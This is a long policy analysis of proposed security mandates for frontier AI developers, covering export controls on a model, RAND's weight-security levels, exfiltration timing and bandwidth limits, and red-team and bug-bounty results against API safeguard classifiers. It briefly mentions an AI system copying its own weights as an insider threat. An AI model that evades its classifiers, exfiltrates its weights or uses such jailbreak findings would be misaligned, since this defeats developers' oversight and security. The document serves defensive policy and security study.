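Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, argues on national security grounds that each month the United States keeps China and other adversaries from stealing its progress is a month to build safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards*. On this reasoning, a lock is worth having even if it only delays a thief. But the bill Whitesides was promoting relies on voluntary standards against distillation, and a person can accept everything he says about theft and still doubt that the law should compel anyone to prevent it.

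### Mandates mostly shift the risk

Critics of mandates can cite the June 2026 order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Two days later, more than 100 cybersecurity professionals published an open letter at freefable.org asking Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross to lift the order. According to SC Media, the letter describes Mythos-class models as "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. The signatories argue that the jailbreak behind the order only let users review code for security flaws, which they do not consider an offensive ability.

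Katie Moussouris, who helped create the Pentagon's first programme for paying outside hackers to report flaws, sets out the technical argument in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. She had read the research paper about the jailbreak and believed she was the only outside expert who had. A model must be able to recognise a fault in code to repair it, so in her view the vendor cannot remove that ability without making the model worse at defence. Attackers can also use foreign and open-weight models that US export controls do not reach. She concludes that the order harmed defenders without impeding attackers.

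Moussouris had seen something similar in 2013, when the members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, an international agreement on export controls, added "intrusion software" to their control list. The wording was so broad that it also covered people who reported vulnerabilities or responded to attacks. She served on the US expert group that spent years negotiating exemptions for them.

Another complaint is that mandates can require the impossible. AI Village has run public events at the DEF CON hacker conference to expose the weaknesses of AI safeguards. In *On Fable and Export Controls*, the group describes jailbreaks as a basic limitation of language models and argues that officials could not consistently apply a standard of perfect resistance to them. Anthropic likewise said that such a standard would essentially halt new releases by every frontier developer. If every company is in breach, the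 law's effect depends on which company officials decide to pursue.

A mandate can also hold a vendor responsible for facts about its customers that it has no good way to check. After the June order, Greenberg Traurig advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they needed internal controls to assess users' nationality. A vendor cannot tell from a billing address in Ohio whether the customer is a US citizen. A cloud company that sells access through a smaller platform may know even less, because it may never deal with the person who types the request. The vendor can either accept the legal risk or refuse anyone it is unsure about, but most of the people it refuses would have done no harm.

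Critics also worry that companies will buy certificates without improving their security. An auditor can confirm that a vendor has a written policy and trained staff without finding out whether a skilled attacker could get in. If the law rewards certification, the vendor has a reason to choose the least demanding auditor. Even supporters of regulation take this problem seriously, and Anthropic calls it "evaluator shopping."

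Locks reduce users' privacy and lead to refused requests. Anthropic requires 30 days' retention of customer data for Fable 5 so that it can investigate jailbreaks, and concedes that this has a real downside with customers. No law made the company do this, but a vendor that had to prove it monitored its users would probably keep at least as much data. Civil-liberties groups have raised a related objection to age checks on websites. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, for example, argues that compulsory ID checks end anonymous reading and create collections of documents that criminals could steal.

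Refused requests do the most harm to people without a large company behind them. AI Village points out that independent programmers use AI to keep up as attackers exploit flaws sooner after they are discovered. Many of them maintain free software that American companies depend on, and many are not US citizens.

Secrecy adds to the unease, because people cannot easily contest an access rule they have not seen. The signatories of a September letter about public release of the White House's AI framework include Fight for the Future and Restore The Fourth, which campaign against surveillance, as well as the free-market R Street Institute, Public Citizen, and the Consumer Federation of America (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They do not necessarily agree about locks.

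Most of these critics accept some regulation. AI Village says that states have a right to regulate their companies and technologies. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, defended Fable 5 partly by contrasting it with Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. Only those two models, he said, could turn a demonstration of a flaw into a fully autonomous attack, and Anthropic had offered them only to vetted partners, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026). His defence of Fable 5 therefore relies partly on an account lock around the stronger models. The practitioners' arguments concern locks on users and requests, and give no reason to let a vendor guard its weights badly.

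### Set the result and test it

A building code can require brick walls, or it can require walls that withstand fire for two hours. The two-hour rule is a performance standard, which lets the builder use any material that passes the test, including one invented after the code was written.

A performance standard might require that ten skilled attackers with six months and a million dollars fail to copy a model's weights. The developer could meet it with encryption, better-guarded buildings or fewer staff with access. Supporters like this approach because defences against AI misuse change quickly. A law that named a particular kind of classifier could require companies to keep using it after attackers had learned to get around it.

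Ziosi and colleagues (2026) defend a version of this idea in *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a Washington think tank. In their account, S.B. 53 lets developers design their own safety practices, because developers have much of the expertise, and empowers government bodies to verify their claims. They argue that governments acting on too little evidence may entrench rules that do not work, but that waiting for more may leave people exposed to serious harm. A law requiring companies to disclose what they know can inform stricter rules later.

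However, "trust but verify" is looser than a performance standard, because S.B. 53 lets the developer choose the outcome as well as the method. People who favour outcome-based rules have to decide who sets the outcome.

They also have to find someone competent to test it. Anthropic would require each large developer to engage at least one independent evaluator and give it access to the developer's most capable models and the full text of its risk reports. The evaluator would publish a review saying whether it disagreed with the developer's main claims. To discourage developers from shopping for lenient evaluators, an agency could rate evaluators on rigour and assign the best ones to developers at random. A common fund could pay the evaluators, so that none depended on the company it was judging.

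Anthropic's plan has weaker requirements for outside tests of weight locks. Developers would mostly attack their own defences and report the results, and the government would support trials of official or joint testing as the field matured. An evaluator would receive information about a model's safeguards but would not necessarily try to steal the weights.

Few institutions can do this work yet. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no mature group of independent evaluators, and Khan makes a similar criticism of OpenAI's proposal for federal rules. Most of what the proposal needs, including the assessors, does not exist yet, and policymakers would have to build much of it. Companies may not be able to wait, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to Hashim and colleagues.

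The field is also small, and people change jobs within it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who helped write *Trust but Verify*, now works at Anthropic, and Dean Ball, who advised on it, is now at OpenAI. Another of its writers has joined the California Office of Emergency Services. *Trust but Verify* discloses all of these moves, and they do not discredit it, but they help explain why Anthropic's framework suggests a waiting period before evaluators can take jobs at companies they have assessed.

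Supporters of independent testing disagree about what should happen when a developer fails. Khan points out that the evaluator in OpenAI's proposal cannot block a release, whereas Anthropic's June framework would let the government block or reverse one. The framework offers lawmakers several ways to limit that power. For example, they could require the government to go to court, or let it act only on specified violations, such as a missing evaluation or an independent finding of significant catastrophic risk.

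The draft bill that Anthropic later shared with Congress is narrower. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the government could block a model only over a foreseeable, near-term risk that it would cause more than $1 billion in damage, or kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escapes its developer's control. Only the Commerce Department could act, and it would have to persuade a federal judge in Washington.

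In Congress, the MONITOR and FRONTIER bills rely on independent verification organisations, while the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies. Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three, though most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months. They also report that the revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards. The July text would have let an official set minimum requirements. Without a standard, a verifier can check whether a developer kept its promises but has less basis for judging them too weak. Gottheimer would give the job of verification to the NSA instead.

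### Publish the weights

Advocates of open weights start from the history of software. Programmers who shared their code disproved the view, held by most of the industry in the 1980s, that software would advance only if companies kept tight control of their code. Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter to Washington dated 24 July, notes that software from the open-source community now supports most of the internet. In *Open letters about AI development*, Willison (2026) reads the letter, which he says Microsoft shepherded, as an attempt to prevent government limits on open-weight models after what had happened to Fable 5. Microsoft eventually counted more than 270 companies and organisations as signatories.

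The letter disputes the assumption that locking a model makes it safe. Closed models can also suffer breaches and misuse, and customers have to rely on the vendor's account of how they work. If determined attackers can get past the lock, it mostly keeps out people who would have obeyed the rules.

In a blog post quoted by Axios, Nvidia adds that defenders respond more slowly when they cannot inspect, adapt and run advanced AI on their own machines. For example, a hospital's security team that relies on a vendor's API during an attack may have to send sensitive records outside the hospital, and a classifier may mistake the team's questions for an attacker's. A model on the hospital's own servers avoids both problems, and no vendor can switch it off.

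Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, worries more about power. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, he rejects the idea that AI is so dangerous that the only safe path is to concentrate it in very few hands. He argues that people who hoped an absolute power would look after them have not historically ended up safe. An access lock concentrates power directly, because whoever runs it decides who may use the model. The June order illustrates this worry, since one government letter to one company led to every customer losing two models.

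The libertarian Cato Institute's *Open Source AI May Be a Solution, Not a Threat* argues that the greater risk at present is the damage government would do to innovation and liberty by favouring one kind of model over another. It says that different users need different things and that a variety of models makes it harder for a government to interfere with people's access to information, but it does not claim that open models are always better.

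Advocates also cite competition with China. Chinese laboratories already supply the world's default open-weight models, according to the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. If American companies lock all their models, developers who want to run and modify a model themselves will build on Chinese ones. The institute proposes giving AI companies the antitrust exemption they want so that they can cooperate against theft and distillation. In return, the companies would release capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, once the models had passed independent risk evaluations. The institute admits that the range of models strong enough to compete and safe enough to publish may be narrow.

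Few people in this camp want every model published regardless of risk. Meta announced in August that it would release the weights of Muse Glimmer and a version of Muse Spark 1.2. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reports that Zuckerberg also said then that Meta's independent board would have the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each release met them. The board has to do this review before publication because it cannot recall a model afterwards.

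The companies on each side stand to gain from their position. NDTV's *The Great AI Rift* points out that open models need chips, which Nvidia sells, and that Meta earns its money from advertising, so free models cost it little and undercut competitors who charge. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to closed models and would give away their product by publishing the weights. These interests are a reason to check each side's factual claims, but they do not show which are true.

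A government could let every developer publish its model weights and still require those who keep theirs secret to guard them properly. The July letter accepts that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models are a legitimate concern, and Microsoft's copy recommends targeted legal and commercial measures against such efforts.

### Companies that hold several views at once

Anthropic wants a legal duty to secure weights, independent evaluators and a government power to block releases. Its objection to the June order is compatible with this position. In its June statement, Anthropic said that the power to block should rest on a statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear and grounded in technical facts, and that the order did not meet this standard.

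Its position on state law has been less clear. The June framework says Congress should override state rules only if it passes federal rules at least as strong as the framework. The draft bill would override some state laws on risk disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, although it includes a narrower power to block models than the framework does.

OpenAI also belongs to more than one camp. It keeps its best models behind an API and proposed federal rules that include an outside evaluator, but Willison lists it as a later signatory of the open-weights letter. Microsoft's list of the letter's signatories also includes Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. A cloud company can earn money from hosting both open and closed models.

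### Six questions of fact

Some of the disagreement is about values, such as how much privacy people should give up for safety. Much of the rest depends on six questions that evidence can help answer.

1. **Can developers keep their weights from being taken?** The case for required weight locks is strongest if better security would stop many thieves who currently have a chance. If only a handful of governments could steal a frontier model, and no affordable lock would stop them, a mandate would buy some delay at most.
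2. **Do safeguards on an API stop people who already have access?** Supporters of locks do not need a perfect classifier, but it has to make serious misuse much harder. Critics expect skilled attackers to get through while defenders put up with the refusals.
3. **Can vendors verify who their users are?** A passport check may identify an honest customer and miss a criminal with a borrowed account. The answer may also differ for identity, location and nationality.
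4. **Do locks matter when people can download a comparable model?** If open-weight models lag the frontier by years, a lock on the best model withholds something valuable from attackers. If the gap is a few months, the lock has to justify its cost within that time.
5. **What did copy-protection mandates achieve in other industries?** Film, music and software companies have had legal backing for their locks for decades. Their experience may show whether such laws reduced copying or mainly inconvenienced paying customers and researchers.
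6. **Who tests the lock, and who pays when it fails?** Outcome-based rules need testers who are skilled, independent and numerous enough for the work. Liability also does less good if whoever owes the damages cannot afford to pay them.

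## Whether developers can keep model weights from being taken

Developers can probably stop most criminals and many dishonest employees from copying a model's weights if they accept slower and less convenient work. No developer is known to claim it can stop the strongest governments' top-priority operations. A law requiring better locks could therefore prevent some thefts, but nobody yet knows how to meet a requirement to protect weights from everyone.

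### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Most of the vocabulary in this debate comes from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024. Its researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies, and read the public record of past break-ins. They then listed 38 attack vectors, or ways of getting closer to the weights. A vector made the list if someone had used it in a real attack, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts testified to uses that were not public. The 38 vectors fall into nine groups:

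- running unauthorised code on the company's machines (4)
- misusing genuine logins (4)
- defeating the system that checks logins (4)
- going around that system, for example through a less secure copy (3)
- attacks specific to AI (5)
- reaching isolated networks or eavesdropping on equipment (3)
- physical entry, up to an armed break-in (7)
- compromising a supplier (3)
- recruiting, placing or pressuring people (5)

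A company usually has to close all of these routes, because one gap can be enough. Better passwords do nothing about a bribed engineer.

The experts rated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how feasible each attack vector was for five classes of attacker. They assumed the target was an average technology company with basic security, so the ratings do not estimate an attacker's chance of stealing weights from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each rating is also only a rough average of the experts' opinions. Between eight and a dozen of the vectors (the study gives both figures) appear to be feasible only for states.

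Each security level is the defence needed against one class of attacker:

| Level | Attacker it should stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of what the level demands |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | Basic encryption, two-step logins, a record of who opened the weights |
| SL2 | Professional opportunist | One capable person, several weeks, $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers, outside penetration tests, a response team on call |
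| SL3 | Crime syndicate or insider | Ten professionals, several months, $1 million; or an employee with access | A few central copies, restricted interfaces, background checks, two independent layers of defence |
| SL4 | Standard operation by a leading state | 100 specialists, a year, $10 million | Physically separate storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operation by the strongest states | 1,000 specialists with skills years ahead of public knowledge, several years, $1 billion | A completely isolated network except for serving customers, protection equal to that for top-secret material, eight independent layers |

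Each level includes the requirements of the levels below it. A layer is independent if it should hold even after all the others have failed. The definition of SL5 is more cautious than the rest. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attacker, while a system at SL5 "could plausibly be claimed to" do so.

RAND says the levels are not a standard for companies to comply with, and they do not specify how much protection a given model needs. The experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about almost everything at the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Writing "SL4" into a statute would mean taking a side in that disagreement.

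### How developers guard the file

A company first has to know where its copies of the weights are, because a thief can look for a forgotten copy instead of attacking a well-guarded one. At SL2, researchers may copy the weights to other servers, and the company need not track every copy. Each copy must meet the same security requirements, though, and the company must either block copies that don't or regularly search its network for them. At SL3, the weights stay in a few central places, and a new full copy needs approval from several people, including a senior executive.

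The company also has to decide who can access the weights. For SL3, RAND suggests that at most 100 people should be able to run their own code on the weights through an interface with limited output. At most 50 should work with the weights directly on an isolated network, and at most 20 should be able to make copies. Some of the experts insisted that the weights cannot be secure unless the total falls to the low tens, while others considered such a cut unnecessary or unworkable.

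Everybody else works through a hardened interface, which lets them use the model without opening the weights file. A researcher who wants to fine-tune a model, for example, can send in training data and get back only the results needed for the next step. This makes some safety research harder, because many popular tools for debugging models and studying how they work internally need to read all the weights. Such tools do not meet the SL3 conditions unless researchers use them on an isolated network.

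Ordinary encryption protects the weights in storage and in transit, but a chip normally has to decrypt them before it can calculate with them. Confidential computing keeps the decrypted weights in an area of the hardware that the rest of the machine cannot inspect. The experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step in 2024, although the versions for AI chips did not then resist physical attacks. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, report that important gaps remain: some protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips still depend on a separate processor, and commercial designs do not try to stop an attacker who can physically tamper with the hardware. A developer that buys its chips cannot fix these gaps by itself, and new security features take years to design.

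Even with these measures, developers have to trust some employees. SL3 calls for background checks on all staff and extensive screening every six months for those with access to the weights. RAND cites a US Defense Department report on employees convicted of taking data, which found that somebody had noticed worrying behaviour before the arrest in almost 40% of cases. Training staff to report concerns is therefore worthwhile, but the figure also suggests that in most cases there was no warning, or none that anyone recognised. A foreign intelligence service can also prepare a candidate long before they apply, so their record may be clean.

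### How long it takes to copy a model

Limits on outgoing data take advantage of the size of the file. Take a model with one trillion parameters (the individual numbers that make up the weights), and suppose the company stores each in one byte, or eight bits. The file is 8 trillion bits. The time to copy it is simply the size divided by the speed of the connection:

- At 1 gigabit per second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 billion = 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.
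- At 1 megabit per second, 8 trillion ÷ 1 million = 8 million seconds, or about 93 days.

A thief could take the weights overnight at the faster speed, before the security team came in, but would need three months at the slower speed, which would give the team time to notice.

However, a thief may not need the whole file. Models often still work reasonably well when each parameter is shortened to four bits, and part of a model may be enough to provide dangerous abilities. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size. It also suggests a much tighter limit for SL4, under which the data leaving in a year might equal no more than 5% of the size of the weights. The following table applies these figures to the same model:

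| What the thief needs | At 1 gigabit per second | At 1 megabit per second | At 5% of the file per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full file | 2.2 hours | 93 days | 20 years |
| A four-bit version | 1.1 hours | 46 days | 10 years |
| A tenth of the file | 13 minutes | 9 days | 2 years |

A delay is useful only if somebody discovers the theft in time. According to RAND, most advanced state intrusions last for years before the victim notices, so a 93-day delay may achieve little against a state. A limit that stretches the theft over 20 years is much more useful, because the model would probably be obsolete before the thief finished.

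Limits on outgoing data also restrict the answers a company can send to customers. Five percent of a one-terabyte weight file is 50 gigabytes, which spread over a year is about 1,600 bytes per second. If a token takes up about four bytes of text, the company could send out some 400 tokens, or 300 words, per second. That might be enough for one server with a few users, but it would be far too little for a data centre that served millions. The experts disagreed sharply about output limits. Some called them an excellent tool that barely affects legitimate work, while others called them ineffective and very harmful to it. Judging by these figures, the answer probably depends on the model, since a tight limit is much easier to apply to one that only the company's own researchers use.

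*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes checking a model's output for signs of smuggled data. The scheme aims to increase the time needed to covertly copy the weights from minutes or hours to days or years. It is meant to move a company from SL3 towards SL4 while it continues to serve customers.

Even a perfect limit on the network would leave other routes open:

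- Somebody could carry the weights out of the building on a storage device.
- An intruder could use the model where it is, without copying anything.
- A thief could take the model's architecture or the company's research methods, which are far smaller than the weights.
- An outsider could imitate the model by distillation, through accounts that look like those of ordinary customers.

The developer also sometimes has to move full copies of the weights, for example to open a new data centre, and it needs a separate procedure to protect them in transit.

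### Known thefts and leaks

In February 2023, Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for access. Within about a week, somebody had posted the weights online, and Meta could not get them back. A Mistral model also leaked in January 2024. The company's chief executive said an employee of an early customer had released a compressed version. RAND's count is based on these two leaks.

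Meta and Mistral had given copies of their weights to outside researchers and customers, and someone passed them on. Neither leak seems to have involved breaking into the developer's own storage, so better encryption there would have made no difference. A hardened interface for the researchers and customers might have helped.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports no publicly confirmed outright theft of a frontier model's weights as of December 2025. This is weak evidence that none has happened, because many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the advanced state attacks they knew of had never become public. A government that had stolen a model would have good reason to keep quiet, and the developer might not know about the theft.

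Intruders and employees have taken things other than weights from companies that build AI. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US intelligence research programme, describes how prosecutors charged a Google employee with stealing AI trade secrets to start a company in China. In an earlier case, former Tesla engineers were accused of taking code for its Autopilot driving system to a Chinese employer. The report describes neither case as a theft of weights, but both involved people who already had access.

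*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a newsletter article, describes two other reported breaches. In 2023, a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained private information about its technology. In April 2026, an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through access the company had given a contractor. The group reportedly used the model, which is different from copying its weights, and Anthropic could still shut them out. This is still another case in which outsiders got in through a partner.

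### What developers claim, and who has checked

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it announced that it had activated a stronger set of protections called ASL-3. ASL stands for AI Safety Level, Anthropic's own scale, and its numbers do not correspond exactly to RAND's. The protections included early limits on outgoing data and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed them at criminal groups and other attackers without state backing. Shortly before the announcement, it had narrowed the standard to exclude sophisticated insiders, meaning employees who had, or could request, lasting access to systems that process the weights. RAND's SL3 covers insiders, such as a senior member of the research team. A company could therefore meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3 on insiders, one of the threats that most worried the experts.

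*Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the frontier companies as a group at roughly SL3, though this is one outside estimate and is not based on a test of their defences. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* is more cautious, saying that security varies across the industry and may be insufficient against sophisticated attackers. Some developers have committed to protecting their weights from crime syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public security commitments.

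There appears to be no published test in which skilled outsiders tried to take a leading developer's weights and failed. Companies hire outside testers but have good reasons to keep the detailed results secret, so the public mostly has to rely on what companies say about their own security. A regulator could read the results in confidence and at least report whether the testers succeeded.

Any security level a company reaches may also become easier to defeat as AI models get better at hacking. RAND's experts assessed what attackers could do in 2024. *The AI Security Landscape*, testimony from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, reports that Anthropic's Mythos was the first model to complete every task in CyBench, a widely used test of finding and exploiting software flaws. A version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved a complex simulated network built by the UK's AI Security Institute. If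 ten criminals with such tools can do work that used to take a hundred specialists, the measures listed under SL3 will no longer stop the attackers they were meant for. The same tools help defenders find flaws before attackers do, and nobody has measured which side gains more when the target is model weights.

The model might also try to copy its own weights. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) lists weight copying among the harms that a malicious insider or an AI system acting on its own could cause. Thiergart and colleagues treat such a system as another kind of insider threat. They expect most defences against foreign states to help against it too, but their draft does not yet include measures designed specifically for it.

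### Reaching SL4 and SL5

In 2024, RAND said that Security Level 5 (SL5) was not possible and that protecting an internet-connected model from the most capable attackers was not feasible. It estimated that some of the necessary measures could take about five years to develop. RAND also suspected that companies could not reach SL4 with standard cloud services, though they might with a specialised service.

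Thiergart and colleagues published the first draft of a standard for SL5 in March 2026. They belong to the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded a year earlier. The group wants to make it possible by 2028 or 2029 for a company to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI, who do not necessarily endorse everything in it.

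Under the draft standard, a developer would keep its most sensitive models on a network with no outside connections. The weights would sit there in "weight enclaves", small groups of machines that run only approved and digitally signed code. Each enclave would have to fit in one building, and hardware would limit how much data could leave it. Larger transfers would travel on encrypted storage devices. The buildings would follow rules for rooms that hold secret intelligence, including shielding against stray radio signals, and nobody would enter the most sensitive areas alone.

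Such a network could not serve ordinary customers over the internet. The draft is mainly for a company whose AI systems do most of its AI research, so that its model is worth more for internal use than for sale. Even such a company could be severely hampered, because developers often spread training across several sites, and the limit on outgoing data could make this impossible or force them to invent new methods.

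The draft also lists problems its authors have not solved. They do not know whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help, whether any encrypted long-distance link between enclaves can keep out a determined state, or whether anyone can reliably detect malicious material hidden in training data. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda from July, likewise calls protection against top-tier attackers one of the hardest problems in AI security.

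Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5. The proposal fits the RAND study Nevo led, which found that SL5 would probably require help from the national security community. A company can buy better security, but it needs the government for classified warnings and security clearances.

### What a mandate would add

Many large developers already describe their security voluntarily. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of 12 companies and finds that protecting weights is a common element. For these companies, a law such as S.B. 53 mainly turns a public promise into one the state can enforce. A company could still drop sophisticated insiders from the threats it plans for, as Anthropic did in 2025, if it explained the change. The law changes more for a large developer that has promised nothing, because it must at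 least put something in writing and keep to it.

A duty to achieve a specified result could change more. In 2024, RAND gave frontier companies a list of urgent measures, including fewer copies, fewer authorised people, hardened interfaces and programmes against insider threats. RAND judged that companies could carry out most of these within about a year but had not yet done so comprehensively. Companies have surely made progress since then, but market incentives had not been enough to make them adopt protection they could afford. A law requiring that protection would reduce risk because it would place the cost on the developer, the party best able to prevent theft.

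The same law would work less well if it demanded SL5 now. If a state paid a thousand specialists to steal a company's model weights, and the company had done everything that current technology allows, a fine would shift some of the loss onto the company without making the theft less likely. Lawmakers could instead require developers to start the slow work, such as designing secure buildings and ordering better chips, and help with the parts that only a government can do. RAND doubted that companies would develop the most advanced measures unless somebody pushed them.

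Any fixed list of measures would also protect less as attackers improved. A performance standard would automatically become stricter if it let testers use the best AI tools available at the time.

### Copies held by clouds, partners and governments

The state laws and the EU's Article 55 impose duties on the company that develops or provides the model. A cloud company that only stores another company's weights is not the model's developer. The most sensible reading is that the developer's security plan must cover the weights wherever it sends them, but that the state can penalise only the developer. The developer would then have to use a contract to make the cloud company protect the weights. This is easier for a developer that can threaten to move its business than for one that depends on a single supplier of computing power.

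RAND's levels are stricter here because they apply to every copy of the weights. At SL3, the machines that hold the weights cannot run other companies' work, and no third-party service may have access to the weights. Suppliers who could reach sensitive material must be as secure as the developer. RAND also covers "on-premises deployment", in which another organisation runs the model on its own equipment. The LLaMA and Mistral leaks suggest copies held by other organisations deserve at least as much attention as the developer's own. A legislature could cover these copies by extending the duty to anyone who knowingly holds a frontier model's unreleased weights.

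Government agencies might also hold a model's weights, either to use the model on a classified network or to test it without safeguards. The state laws bind developers, so California probably could not fine a federal agency such as the NSA for losing weights. Agencies follow their own security rules, which are often much stricter than a company's. But RAND includes several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that suffered severe breaches despite investing heavily in security. If a law required developers to hand over weights for review, every agency that kept a copy would become another target for theft. Reviewers could instead do much of their testing on the developer's machines, provided that the developer could not watch or interfere.

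## Whether safeguards on an API stop misuse by people who have access

A weight lock has no effect on a criminal who opens an account and asks the model for help. To stop them, the vendor relies on the model's trained refusals, safeguard classifiers, and later checks for misuse. Published tests suggest that the best of these safeguards stop most people who copy known jailbreaks and make specialists work for days. Some specialists have still gotten through, and most of the test results come from the vendor.

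### How a classifier sits between user and model

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are the same model, but Fable 5 has extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology. The gap between them gives an idea of what the safeguards block. In one test, models had to turn known Firefox crashes into working exploits. With no safeguards, Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of trials, compared with 8.8% for Opus 4.8, which Anthropic already sold to the public.

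Anthropic screens Fable 5's cybersecurity traffic in two stages. A probe, which is a small detector that analyzes the numbers the model computes as it processes text, checks everything. It passes anything suspicious to a second, larger AI model trained as a classifier, and the two results together determine whether to block the conversation. This saves computing power because the larger classifier processes only a fraction of the traffic. Anthropic trained the classifiers on examples of forbidden exchanges, variations that resemble jailbreaks, and attacks from its automated testers. It gave extra weight to long, multi-step tasks, which it considers the main route to widespread abuse.

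When Fable 5's classifiers block a request, most interfaces send it to Opus 4.8 instead and notify the user. An attacker may still get some help, but from a weaker model with its own safeguards. The classifiers therefore leave the attacker with roughly the hacking help they could get before Fable 5's release.

The block can also come late. On a benchmark of flaws in the Chrome browser's code engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, but only after an average of 27 turns. Nobody in the test was trying to evade the classifiers, so their 99% detection rate would probably be lower against a determined attacker.

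### Choosing the threshold

A classifier in effect gives each request a score for how dangerous it looks, and the vendor blocks requests that score above a chosen threshold. Attackers and defenders often ask for similar things, so their scores overlap. A lower threshold catches more attacks but also blocks more legitimate work.

Suppose a vendor receives a million requests about computer security, of which 1,000 come from attackers. The figures below are invented:

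| Threshold | Attacks blocked | Attacks missed | Legitimate requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 900 | 100 | 4,995 (0.5%) |
| Low | 990 | 10 | 49,950 (5%) |

The lower threshold stops 90 more attacks but blocks 44,955 more legitimate requests, or about 500 for every extra attack. If each wrongful block wastes $5 of a programmer's time, the lower threshold is worthwhile as long as stopping an attack prevents more than about $2,500 of damage on average. Most successful cyberattacks cost far more than that, but most requests from would-be attackers never lead to a successful attack. The vendor also bears little of either cost, because programmers lose the time and attacks mostly harm third parties.

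As a precaution, Anthropic blocks some requests that are probably harmless. It calls these requests the safety margin, and it made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch. With this margin, a user who gets past the classifier may only get help with a request that was probably harmless, which Anthropic calls a minor jailbreak. For example, a user might persuade the model to scan a public website after the classifier wrongly blocked the request. Narrow harmful jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks are more serious because they unlock tasks that are actually dangerous.

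As of 30 June, Anthropic had classified every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor. That may be right, but the company both drew the boundary between the margin and the dangerous requests and decided which side each jailbreak fell on.

How much the safeguards hinder honest users is harder to establish. *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), Anthropic's launch announcement, reports that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes real attempts at misuse, so it is not a rate of wrongful blocks. It also averages over all customers, and a security engineer will trigger the classifiers much more often than a novelist. In biology and chemistry, Anthropic deliberately sent most requests to Opus 4.8. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, thezvi's commentary on the system card, describes the range of biology questions affected as sometimes comically broad.

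### Tests before Fable 5's release

Anthropic published the results of eight sets of attacks on its cybersecurity safeguards. Several testers attacked Opus 4.8 fitted with safeguards very similar to Fable 5's, rather than Fable 5 itself.

| Tester | Model attacked | Effort | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute (AISI) | Fable 5 | A few hours, then about two more days | A jailbreak for single questions, which sometimes also worked for several steps of an attack |
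| Public bug bounty, run with the security company Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts | Two jailbreaks, each for one task; none universal |
| Private bug bounty, also with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions | No jailbreak |
| Trajectory Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Roughly ten days | A Firefox exploit and several simpler tasks; none universal |
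| 10a Labs | Mostly Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 20 hours on ransomware | No jailbreak |
| ALICE | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Not stated | No task completed; uneven blocking of borderline requests |
| Unnamed partner | Fable 5 | 30 publicly known jailbreaks | No help with harmful single questions |
| Anthropic's automated attacker | Fable 5 | Up to 400 turns per run | 5% of tasks completed, against 57% for Opus 4.8 with its ordinary safeguards |

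The launch announcement highlights "over 1,000 hours" of outside testing without a universal jailbreak. The system card gives 1,000 hours only as a rough estimate of the effort behind the 100,000 attempts in the public bounty, all of them on Opus 4.8. That is about 36 seconds per attempt, so many of the attempts were probably casual. Anthropic also discloses that participants could not connect their own software to the model through an API, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and could not go back a step after being blocked. A criminal with paid access would face neither restriction.

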